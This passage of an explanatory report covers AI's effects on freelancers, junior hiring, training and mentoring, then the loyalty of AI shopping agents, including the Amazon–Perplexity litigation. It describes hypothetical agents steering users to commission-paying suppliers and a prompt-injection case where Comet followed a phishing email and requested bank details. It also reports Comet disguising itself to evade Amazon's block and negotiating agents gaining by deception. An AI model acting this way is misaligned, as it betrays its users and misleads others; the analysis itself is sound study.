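The fall for skill does not necessarily mean that clients care less about skill. The Shapley values measure how far a piece of information moves predicted demand above or below the average. If translators as a group lose work, a profile that identifies someone as a translator will predict fewer contracts, even if clients still choose the best translator they can find. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions had to fall in total because demand fell. The rise for price is more informative because it happened despite that overall fall.

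Two further tests measure the premium for skill more directly. Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into halves by how much their skills and reputation had added to predicted demand before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts then narrowed 6.2% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and 10.3% more in the final year. Some of the stronger half may have had unusually busy years before 2023, but that would explain the result only if such years were more common in exposed work. In the second test, demand shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. The shift was not statistically significant over the whole period, but in the final year it was significant, at 7.9%.

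Translation is the most exposed work in the study. According to the ratings, a language model could at least halve the time for 80% of a translator's tasks without lowering quality, compared with 20% for accounting and 2% for photography. The figures for the "most exposed" work are therefore estimates for work as exposed as translation, based on a straight line fitted across 102 kinds of work, rather than a direct count of what translators lost.

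The study also doesn't establish what happened to pay. Siddiq and Zhang had only the hourly rates freelancers advertised in March 2026, so they could see demand moving towards cheaper workers but not whether anyone had cut their rates.

Brookings' earlier study, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that freelancers in more exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less after new AI software appeared in 2022. These figures suggest they earned about 3% less per contract, because of either lower rates or smaller jobs. Experienced freelancers suffered more than others, the opposite of what happened to experienced employees.

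Siddiq and Zhang's sample can't show whether newcomers took the work, because it includes only people who already had a contract in 2022. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study that can, covering 312,143 freelancers on a large platform. After ChatGPT's release, many new freelancers joined, while the total number of contracts and total earnings stayed steady. Average earnings per freelancer therefore fell, much as they did for taxi drivers after ride-hailing apps arrived.

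### Why radiologists are a poor test

People who doubt that AI makes expertise cheap often cite radiologists' record pay, which shows that good software doesn't automatically make an occupation less valuable. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when AI guidance lets newcomers do experts' work, because the law keeps newcomers out of radiology. On Upwork, by contrast, anyone with an AI can offer to translate for a low price.

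Autor and Thompson's model would also predict record pay if AI took over the easier readings and left radiologists the harder ones, so today's record pay is weak evidence about their future pay.

### Cheaper expertise or fewer beginners

| | If expertise becomes cheap | If AI does beginners' work | US employees so far | Freelancers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | More enter | Employers hire fewer | Fewer hires in exposed occupations | Many newcomers |
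| Experts' work | Cheaper workers take some of it | Demand holds up or grows | Employment holds up | Demand shifts to cheaper workers |
| Experts' pay | Falls | Rises | Little change in base pay | Lower earnings in exposed occupations |

The evidence from freelancers is fairly consistent with AI making expertise cheaper. Among employees, beginners have lost ground but seniors' pay has not clearly risen, so only half of the other pattern has appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age. In exposed jobs, base pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed at the same firm and slightly faster for older people starting a new job. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are largest in the highly paid occupations where AI exposure is greatest. Employers are also slow to change salaries, so three and a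 half years may be too short for a difference to emerge.

Demand for experienced staff seems to have held up. Revelio Labs' *AI drives a wedge between junior and senior hiring* (2025) found that where AI exposure was 10 percentage points higher, demand for entry-level workers was 11% lower and demand for other workers was 7% higher. This finding is not fully independent of Hosseini and Lichtinger's, since Revelio Labs also supplied their data.

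Software development has so far gone against Autor and Thompson's forecast of more entrants and lower pay for beginners. The number of young developers in the ADP data has fallen, and the base pay of those who remain at first grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although the difference has since narrowed. Young developers' average pay may have risen only because firms hired fewer of the lowest-paid ones.

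The contrast between employees and freelancers may be partly due to what the buyer is paying for. A client who wants one document translated can take a chance on a cheap newcomer who uses AI. An employer who hires a graduate pays a salary for months before the graduate is much use, and will hesitate if AI might soon do the work. Freelancers also compete for single tasks with clear results, and clients can most easily accept someone less qualified for that kind of work.

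### Telling guidance from automation

The number of beginners in work can fall even when AI only helps people do their jobs. The customer-support assistant that helped beginners most raised output per hour by 15% on average. If customers ask the same number of questions, a firm with such an assistant needs about 13% fewer hours of work (1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.87). It could cut those hours by not replacing people who leave, so it may hire fewer beginners even though the assistant makes each one better at the job. Customer support is among the occupations where employment of young people has fallen most clearly.

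Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate the two uses with records from Anthropic, which classifies conversations with its AI, Claude, by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the AI. An occupation where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common had about 10% lower growth in young workers' employment. Working with the AI had no clear link with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2% higher employment growth for workers aged 41 to 49. These results favour automation as the explanation for the fall in hiring. But the records cover only Claude, and they count a programmer who asks it to write a whole function as handing over a task, even though the programmer keeps the job and checks the result.

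Hosseini and Lichtinger have perhaps the most telling evidence, because they looked at which tasks employers still wanted juniors to do. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs at firms that had adopted AI, but not in those for senior jobs. If AI guidance were spreading expertise, juniors should also have started to take on work that seniors used to do, but the researchers found no measurable shift. Advertisements are only a rough guide to what people do once hired, though, and a firm might let juniors take on harder work without mentioning it.

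Better data would record whether a person did each piece of work alone, did it with an AI's advice, or at most approved what an AI had done. Researchers would also need the worker's experience and full pay, including bonuses, and the firm's total output, all from before the AI arrived. If AI advice is opening up expert work to juniors, they should do a growing share of the hard tasks, firms should ask for fewer qualifications, and the pay gap between juniors and seniors should narrow. If AI is replacing juniors, software should take over their tasks, and their numbers should fall even at firms whose output is growing. If junior hiring falls while the remaining juniors do harder work, AI advice has probably raised productivity faster than demand has grown.

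Employers and AI companies already hold much of this information, but in separate places. ADP removes the names of its client firms before researchers see the payrolls, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match those payrolls with any record of which firms use AI. An employer that introduced AI to one team at a time, as the customer-support company did, could show what happened to hiring in teams with and without it while both faced the same interest rates.

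## Who will pay to train the next experts

An employer that hires fewer beginners saves money now but may run short of experienced staff later. The work beginners do has traditionally covered much of the cost of training them, so AI that does this work could also remove that source of funding.

### The bargain behind apprenticeship

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers have little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker once she has them. The beginner often can't afford to pay either, and borrowing is hard because no lender can repossess what she has learned. Apprenticeship gets around this. The beginner does routine work for less than it is worth, and the expert teaches her in return. Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* gives the example of a sculptor's apprentice in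 ancient Athens who fetches timber, hauls marble and cleans up while watching the master. In a modern law firm, the routine work might be contract review. A firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to do it, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*.

The expert has to ration the knowledge, since a trainee who learned everything at once could then leave. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) works out the most profitable way to do this. The firm first teaches the novice, for free, just enough to produce about 37% (1/*e*) of a fully trained worker's output. The novice then earns the rest of the knowledge through work. Training takes longer than it needs to because the firm profits from the cheap labour.

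### When the bargain survives

In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), AI has two opposing effects on this arrangement. It raises the floor, meaning what a novice must know before she is more useful than the AI, and it may raise the ceiling, meaning what a fully trained worker can produce with its help. Let *a* be the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI, and *b* the output of a trained worker. Training is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI if

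*R* = *b* / *a* > *e*.

A simplified version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works unpaid for *T* years and then produces *b* a year for herself, and people discount the future at a rate *r*. She will stay as long as she could earn no more than *b* × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> a year elsewhere, so the firm can teach her enough to earn that much at the start. Her work is then worth *T* × *b* × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> to the firm in today's money. This is highest when *T* = 1/*r*, so she starts at *b*/*e*. If *a* is higher than *b*/*e*, the firm has to start her at *a*, which leaves it less knowledge to exchange for her work and shortens training to ln(*R*)/*r* years.

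The table applies these formulas to a law firm with a discount rate of 20% a year.

| | Floor (*a*) | Ceiling (*b*) | *R* | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $100,000 | – | 5 years | $184,000 |
| AI raises only the floor | $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| AI also doubles the ceiling | $80,000 | $200,000 | 2.5 | 4.6 years | $367,000 |
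| AI also triples the ceiling | $80,000 | $300,000 | 3.75 | 5 years | $552,000 |

If recruiting a trainee and getting her started cost the firm $100,000, it would stop training in the second case, although training was profitable before. In the third case *R* is below *e*, yet training is worth twice as much as before AI. Training is therefore certain to survive if the ratio is above *e*, but it can also survive if the ratio is lower. To find its own ratio, a company would have to compare the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of the AI alone, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

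### Why employers may train too little

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one trainee. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models a whole economy and asks which experts do the training. In his model, each trainee ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. Trainees compete for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero. The best experts therefore never receive the full value of what they teach, and they ignore part of that value when they replace trainees with machines.

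Suppose there are as many experts as trainees, and each expert who takes trainees needs four. The best quarter of experts then train everyone. If automation cuts the number each expert needs to two, the best half train everyone. Every trainee still has a place, and output rises at once, but half of the trainees now learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to take anyone on. Skills then improve more slowly from one generation to the next, and this slowdown doesn't appear in employment figures.

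The opposite could happen if automation saved experts so much time that they ran more projects and took on more trainees in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but concedes that direct evidence on who now trains whom is scarce. The evidence that mentors matter is better. He cites a study of a large American company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers were also more likely to poach them, and Becker expected such poaching to discourage firms from training workers.

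*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) centres on this problem. In its model, people learn from the tasks that firms across their industry have not automated, so when one firm automates a task, its rivals' future managers get less training. The firm has no reason to take that loss into account, and no single worker could accept a pay cut large enough to change its decision.

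If learning on the job matters enough, their model has two possible long-run outcomes. In one, cheaper technology helps managers create new kinds of work, beginners learn from this work, and some of them become managers who create more. In the other, which the economists call a human-capital trap, the technology takes over beginners' tasks until nobody learns anything. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so workers bear nearly all of the loss from the trap. The model doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

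Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, show that automation can reduce output even if every market works perfectly. Suppose senior work accounts for 60% of the value an industry produces and junior work for 40%, and machines start doing the junior work for 25% less than juniors cost. By their equations, junior pay falls by 25% and senior pay rises by 21%. Total pay over a career rises slightly, but more of it comes later, so some people choose other work and the industry has fewer seniors in the next generation.

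This lowers total output only when the machines are barely cheaper than juniors. Much better machines make all workers better off in the long run. In US census data, industries where robots and software mainly threatened junior jobs later lost more employment than industries where they mainly threatened senior jobs. This pattern supports the account of career choices but doesn't show that output fell.

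### Knowledge that belongs to everyone

People who solve problems for themselves can also add to what everybody knows. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug and posts the answer on the forum Stack Overflow helps others who run into it later. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how financial markets work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much risk an investor can bear. AI that supplies knowledge of the particular case gives people less reason to study, and their study also kept general knowledge up to date.

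Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one equation. Next year's stock of general knowledge is (1 − δ)*G* + λ*x*, where *G* is this year's stock, δ is the share that goes out of date each year, *x* is people's effort and λ is the amount each unit of effort adds. The stock settles at λ*x*/δ, so halving effort eventually halves it. With less general knowledge, studying a particular case is less useful, so effort may fall again. In the original model, general knowledge disappears if AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI.

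How sharply people cut their effort is crucial, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the model includes no estimate of it. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, but some of that reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in the model don't overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

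Acemoglu and colleagues assume that general knowledge comes only from people, which is the assumption that progress in AI is most likely to undermine. When they let AI generate some knowledge too, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but the rest of their argument holds unless AI is a perfect substitute for human discovery.

### What has happened to mentoring

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, with experienced contributors as mentors. Some newcomers later become mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues analysed 194 messages about AI from the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators.

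Mentors used to judge applicants by their proposals and first contributions, but AI can now produce both. One mentor chose an applicant with a sound proposal who turned out not to know how to run basic commands. Another received 5,000 lines of code at a time from people who expected a review within two days. One newcomer said they couldn't submit more work "until my AI limit renews". Mentors spent more time checking and less time teaching, and one organisation left the mentoring programme because it could no longer cope. AI also helped by preparing introductory material, summarising progress and giving newcomers instant feedback on simple mistakes.

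The study has no figures for how much newcomers learned, and the researchers interviewed none of them. People with complaints may also have been more likely to write to the list. But the interviews suggest that AI made newcomers harder to teach, because their work no longer showed what they understood. The economic models largely leave out this problem. It arose even though Google pays the newcomers, so routine work doesn't finance their training.

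Surgical robots disrupted training before generative AI existed. Beane found that trainee surgeons had fewer opportunities to take part in operations when hospitals used robots. A surgeon at a robot's console can control several instruments alone, whereas conventional surgery often requires a second pair of hands. TinyFish's *What the junior analyst knew* describes later work by Beane and Callen Anthony on a wider pattern they call "inverted apprenticeship," in which senior staff use new technology to build their own skills and depend less on juniors. The trainee surgeons still had jobs, so hiring data would not show that they had lost opportunities to learn.

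### If AI teaches, or replaces, the experts

AI might train people faster than experts do. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this would permanently reduce the number of juniors that firms need. Suppose that each year 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave, and each remaining junior has a 10% chance of qualifying for senior work. By the model's equations, a firm then needs 1.25 juniors per senior to keep its number of seniors steady. If AI doubles the chance of qualifying, the firm needs only 0.63. Lower junior hiring could therefore mean that training has improved.

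If AI only makes staff more productive, the model predicts that firms will freeze junior hiring, run short of seniors and then hire many juniors at once. The old balance eventually returns, but the "lost cohort" that looked for work during the freeze has missed its chance to learn.

People who hope AI will speed up teaching assume that beginners will use it to learn rather than to get answers, and that they can acquire an expert's judgement without working beside one. The classroom experiments suggest that whether beginners use AI to learn depends largely on the tool's design. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that commercial AI gives answers because a tutor that withheld them would lose its users to a competitor. This is one professor's view, based partly on watching students. Employers could still give their trainees a tutor that withholds answers.

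A more radical reply is that the missing experts won't matter, because AI will do their work too. Brookings expects a firm that hires no juniors today to lack seniors in 15 years, so this reply holds only if AI can do senior work by then without experts to direct or correct it. That is a reasonable bet for some occupations, given how quickly agents have improved on the Remote Labor Index. But if it fails, new experts will take years to train. People who train now therefore risk accepting years of low pay for a skill that AI makes unnecessary, so it matters who pays for their training.

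### Who would pay for each remedy

| Remedy | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, or lower pay after training | Trainees | They bear the risk that AI makes the skill worthless |
| Wage subsidies for training | Taxpayers | Some of the money goes to firms that would have trained anyway |
| A tax on profits from automation, with a subsidy for creating new work | Firms that automate | Officials have to distinguish two uses of the same software |
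| Training shared among competitors | Employers in the industry | A firm that stays out can still hire the graduates |
| Protected practice without AI | Employers and mentors | The work takes longer |
| Simulation and longer education | Students, universities or employers | Practice cases earn no revenue |
| Licences that require training | Trainees, and customers through higher prices | The rule doesn't oblige anyone to offer places |
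| A limit on AI's accuracy | Everyone who uses AI | People get worse advice |

The right remedy depends on why training falls short. If trainees can't afford to pay, as in Ide's model, loans or grants could help. They would help less with the problem Afrouzi and colleagues describe, in which firms ignore automation's effect on the whole industry. Afrouzi and colleagues propose the tax and subsidy, both at the same rate, and warn that a tax on all AI could backfire by discouraging the uses that create new work. Asriyan and colleagues find that in their model any policy that prevents the fall in output must hurt someone, such as workers who are already senior and gain from automation without ever having accepted the lower junior pay.

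Singapore already refunds up to 90% of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Such a subsidy can replace the income that juniors no longer bring in, but the government has to judge whether the juniors are learning anything. Training through simulation also needs outside funding. A trainee lawyer may learn as much from reviewing an invented contract as from reviewing a real one, but no client pays for her time.

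Licensing rules can protect learning when trainees would otherwise skip it. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) notes that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. The summary also describes the most drastic remedy, a temporary ban on agentic AI followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible, and it would be hard to defend to a patient whose AI could have given a better diagnosis. They would rather improve how people pool and check what they know.

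Protected practice may take less effort than it seems. Some Summer of Code mentors allow AI but ask newcomers to explain why they wrote the code as they did and how they tested it. Mentors found it almost impossible to prove that AI had written something, so enforcing a ban meant searching for clues. Asking for an explanation still takes their time, but the newcomer can learn from the conversation.

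## Whether an AI agent serves its user

People often hand work to an AI agent because they can't do it or would rather not think about it, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the agent did what was best for them. A mentor who asks a newcomer to explain some code, by contrast, can judge the answer because she could have written the code herself.

Suppose the laundromat's owner asks an agent to buy a drain pump. One supplier sells a suitable pump for $80 and pays no commission. Another sells an equally good one for $95 and pays the agent's provider 10% of the price. If the agent orders the second pump, the provider earns $9.50 and the owner pays $15 more than he needed to. The pump works, so he has no reason to suspect anything.

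The agent could overcharge him without anyone instructing it to. The provider might list partner suppliers first in the search results the agent uses, or train the agent in a way that favours purchases that bring in revenue. The conflict would remain even if every supplier paid the same 10% commission, because the provider would still earn more from a more expensive pump, and nothing if the agent found that the old pump only needed cleaning.

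Other people's interests may differ too. An attendant ordering for his employer may want the pump that arrives soonest, while the employer, who is paying, wants the cheapest. The store controls what the agent can see and may want shoppers to look at advertisements. The company that developed the underlying model may have set limits that none of the others can change. In a conflict, the provider is in a strong position because it writes the standing instructions that the agent receives before any request.

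### What a human buyer would owe the owner

US law has rules for the same conflict when the agent is a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, sets out these rules, and courts often follow it. The table applies four of its duties to a person the owner pays to buy the pump.

| Duty | What it requires | How the buyer could breach it |
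|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Acting for the owner's benefit in everything connected with the job | Choosing the $95 pump for the sake of the commission |
| Care | Working as competently and diligently as such buyers normally do | Not checking that the pump fits the machine |
| Obedience | Following lawful instructions and staying within the authority given | Buying a whole new washing machine |
| Disclosure | Telling the owner facts he would want to know | Keeping quiet about the commission |

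A loyal buyer may still take a commission if the owner knows about it and agrees. An obedient agent has to work out what the principal reasonably wants and sometimes has to ask, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) explains in *Governing AI Agents*. A buyer told to get "the cheapest pump" should not take that literally and buy one that will fail within a month.

### Software as an instrument

The Restatement does not extend these duties to software. According to its commentary, "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so they can be neither agents nor principals. One scholar whom Kolt cites compared such programs to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

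If the agent is only an instrument, the order it places is the owner's order, and he generally has to pay for it. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. If the owner had used a human buyer, he would not have to honour a purchase that went beyond both the authority he gave the buyer and the authority he appeared to give. He lacks that defence with an instrument, such as a fax machine, because it has no authority to exceed.

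An instrument also has no legal duty of loyalty. An owner who discovers that he overpaid has to claim against the provider, whose liability depends on its terms of service, on consumer and tort law, or on whether a court accepts that the provider itself was acting as his agent. Someone who replaces a human buyer with software may therefore unknowingly give up a legal protection.

Scholars disagree about whether the law should stay this way. Kolt points out that the Restatement describes the position only "at present" and that it cites a single article in support. Some of the scholars he reviews would treat software like a human agent whenever people use it like one. Others think the resulting relationship would not resemble agency at all. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman warns that agency law would be least useful for the most autonomous AI, because users could escape liability by arguing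 that the software had exceeded its authority. The blame would then fall on a program that cannot pay damages.

Recent legal changes in Europe deal more with dangerous software than with software that serves someone other than its user. A revised EU directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving negligence, but not merely for overpaying for a purchase. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. The Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper in July 2025 on who should be liable when autonomous AI causes harm, but it made no proposals.

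### Amazon against Perplexity

The most prominent US dispute over whom a shopping agent acts for is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, such an assistant uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, so it works whether or not the site's owner wants it to.

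Amazon set out its complaints about Perplexity in a lawyer's letter, Kaba's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). In 2024 Perplexity placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed, and stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet assistant shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

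The letter describes such agents as acting "purportedly on a customer's behalf". It argues that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and doesn't let customers add a product to a delivery already on its way. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity replied that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". According to FindLaw, Perplexity also argued that Amazon was more worried about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, but Amazon denied this.

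Both companies could be right about each other. A store that sells advertising gains when people browse for themselves, and an AI company can promise loyalty without delivering it. The letter contains no figures on whether Comet's users paid more or received their orders later.

In March 2026 a federal district court in California sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction against the assistant. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises the reasoning: if a website forbids AI agents from entering users' accounts, an agent that continues to do so may be breaking the law even with the user's permission. The order never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*

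On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction against Perplexity's shopping assistant. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for moving around the site. Only the browser on the user's own computer exchanges data with Amazon.

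The judges concluded that the assistant was "a tool, not a person" and that the user was the one gaining access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

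This closely resembles the Restatement's view of software, but the court was interpreting a hacking law, not the law of agency. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. It also decided only who was acting, not who benefited, so a shopper could be the person who "accesses" Amazon even if her assistant steered her towards whichever product earned its provider the most.

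Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case then returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges had limited their decision to the evidence before them, so new facts about how Comet works could still change the outcome.

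The ruling also gives agents no right to enter a store. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, as a footnote confirms, and it can still use technical barriers. Constantin reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before it filed the new complaint, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users instead. Treating the agent as the user's tool protects the user's choice of agent, but it may also make the user responsible for what the agent does.

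### Why a disloyal agent is hard to catch

Employers usually keep human agents loyal by rewarding good work, watching them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three may fail with AI. A bonus doesn't motivate software, a fine doesn't deter it, and it may work too fast or too unpredictably for anyone to monitor. The agent's owner could direct the incentive at the provider instead, for example by paying it a share of whatever the agent saves him. But the provider would then gain by exaggerating what the owner would otherwise have paid.

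One objection to the comparison with human agents is that people can inspect software, so it need not have information that its principal lacks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) replies that developers can't reliably infer what an agent is doing from its internal workings, and that monitoring takes enough resources for the information gap to persist. The problem is worse when one agent divides a job among several others and gives each only the information for its own part.

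Kolt notes that these difficulties usually increase when the principal could not do the task himself. A mechanic who buys pumps every month would know that $95 is too much. The owner could find out only by searching for prices, which is the work he wanted to avoid. Comparing prices wouldn't help him if the agent bought a pump when the fault was a blocked filter. He would need to diagnose the machine to discover the mistake, and even then he couldn't tell whether the agent had favoured a sale or misread the symptoms.

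People who lose a skill are less able to notice when an AI agent isn't acting in their interest. An experienced buyer who has let software choose parts for years may no longer know what parts should cost, and a beginner who has always used it may never have known. The user could ask a second AI to check the first. That might catch an inflated price, but only if the second provider doesn't earn commission from the same suppliers and its AI doesn't make the same mistakes.

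### Agents that users control

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, want to remove conflicts of interest rather than rely on users to catch them. They distinguish a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who deals with both. Online platforms are go-betweens that profit from each side and set the rules under which the sides meet. A provider that takes commission from pump suppliers is in the same position, even if it calls its product the owner's personal assistant.

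They expect large platforms, and AI companies that hope to become platforms, to control most agents by default. These "platform agents" could favour the company's products or those of advertisers. They could also learn enough about users to influence each one individually, whereas today's targeted advertising mostly works by slightly shifting the behaviour of large groups. The more an agent knew about the owner's machines, budget and habits, the more he would lose by switching to another.

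The alternative is an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues think this requires capable AI models that platforms don't own, affordable computing power, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking these agents. They also propose credentials that show what an agent can do and who is responsible for it, and clearing houses that check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion.

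They concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company could start with a loyal agent and change its policy later. Many people may also prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. Running the software on the owner's computer would stop the provider from watching him, but it would not remove a bias toward certain suppliers acquired in training. If suppliers don't pay for the agent, the owner probably will have to. Someone who buys one pump a year could easily pay more for a subscription than the $15 he loses to a biased agent, though someone who uses the agent for all his shopping would not.

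### The platform's reply

Amazon replies that a store has to protect its customers from agents it can't identify. Kaba cites security researchers who found that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker use Comet to steal its user's data. In another test he cites, Comet followed a phishing email to a fake site and asked the user for bank details. Such attacks can work through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent can therefore act against its user even when its provider neither intends this nor gains from it.

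Amazon has similarly complained to reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

Amazon's public statement also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This comparison fits Perplexity's earlier service, which ordered through its own accounts, better than it fits Comet, which works in the customer's existing account. Comet is more like someone helping a diner choose from the menu, which restaurants rarely ask about.

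Security is a good reason for agents to identify themselves, but a weaker reason to exclude them all. Kapoor and colleagues also want agents to carry identification, so the two sides are closer on this than the lawsuit suggests. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives providers a reason to hide it. Identification would serve users better if stores could turn agents away only for specific reasons, such as a known security flaw. Goldman recognises that stores need some legal power to keep out hostile software and that they will claim more than they need.

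Competition rules against blocking would help large platforms as well as independent agents. Muse belongs to Meta, one of the largest platforms, so a rule that opened Amazon to agents would also help Meta come between Amazon and its customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, treats the payment arrangements as unsettled. If Amazon admits agents in return for a share of revenue, the user's agent will have a financial tie to the store.

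### Whether a stronger model gets a better deal

A loyal agent still won't get its owner a good price if it bargains badly. Researchers have had language models negotiate with one another in several experiments, mostly using models much weaker than today's.

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), language models played a seller whose object cost $40 to produce and a buyer willing to pay up to $60. A price of $50 would have split the gain equally. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying an average of $41 across different sellers, so it kept about $19 of the $20 gain for its side. As sellers, all the models obtained similar prices.

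*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated bargaining between AI agents acting for consumers and for shops. Stronger models tended to get better deals in both roles, and within the Qwen family, larger models did better than smaller ones. But the choice of seller model affected the price more than the choice of buyer model. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the price reductions achieved by the best and worst buyer models differed by only 2.6%. A consumer who paid for a better agent might therefore gain less than a shop that did the same.

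Even a strong agent can do little for a user who has no other seller to turn to. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), buyers did worse against a monopoly seller whatever model they used. If a store shut out agents it didn't control, they could still buy elsewhere, but their position would be weaker if no other store had the right pump. In the same study, letting some buyers use deception raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 10.6 percentage points and generally improved the buyers' results. An agent that served only its user might therefore have reason to lie to everyone else, which is one argument for the clearing houses that Kapoor and colleagues propose.

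In a more recent experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts when only the buyer had private information about demand. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational negotiators. After accounting for the cost of delay, they achieved 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the ideal. More capable models achieved more and were less likely to accept a contract that left their own side worse off than no deal. These gains are the total for both sides, so they don't measure whether a particular user got a better price.

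Together these results suggest that a stronger model usually helps its user, though how much depends on the other side's model and on the alternatives. But each agent tested had only one side to represent. If a buyer's agent also earned commission for its provider, greater skill could serve either the buyer or the provider. A more capable agent might find the $80 pump sooner, or it might argue more convincingly for the $95 one.

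### How to test for loyalty

A customer's satisfaction is weak evidence of an agent's loyalty, because the owner with the $95 pump is satisfied too. A randomised test would provide better evidence. Auditors would give an agent many identical shopping tasks and randomly vary which supplier paid commission, while keeping prices, quality and delivery the same. A loyal agent's choices would not depend on the commission. The auditors would need the provider's cooperation, or a regulator's power to require it, because they would have to change the payments in the system the agent uses.

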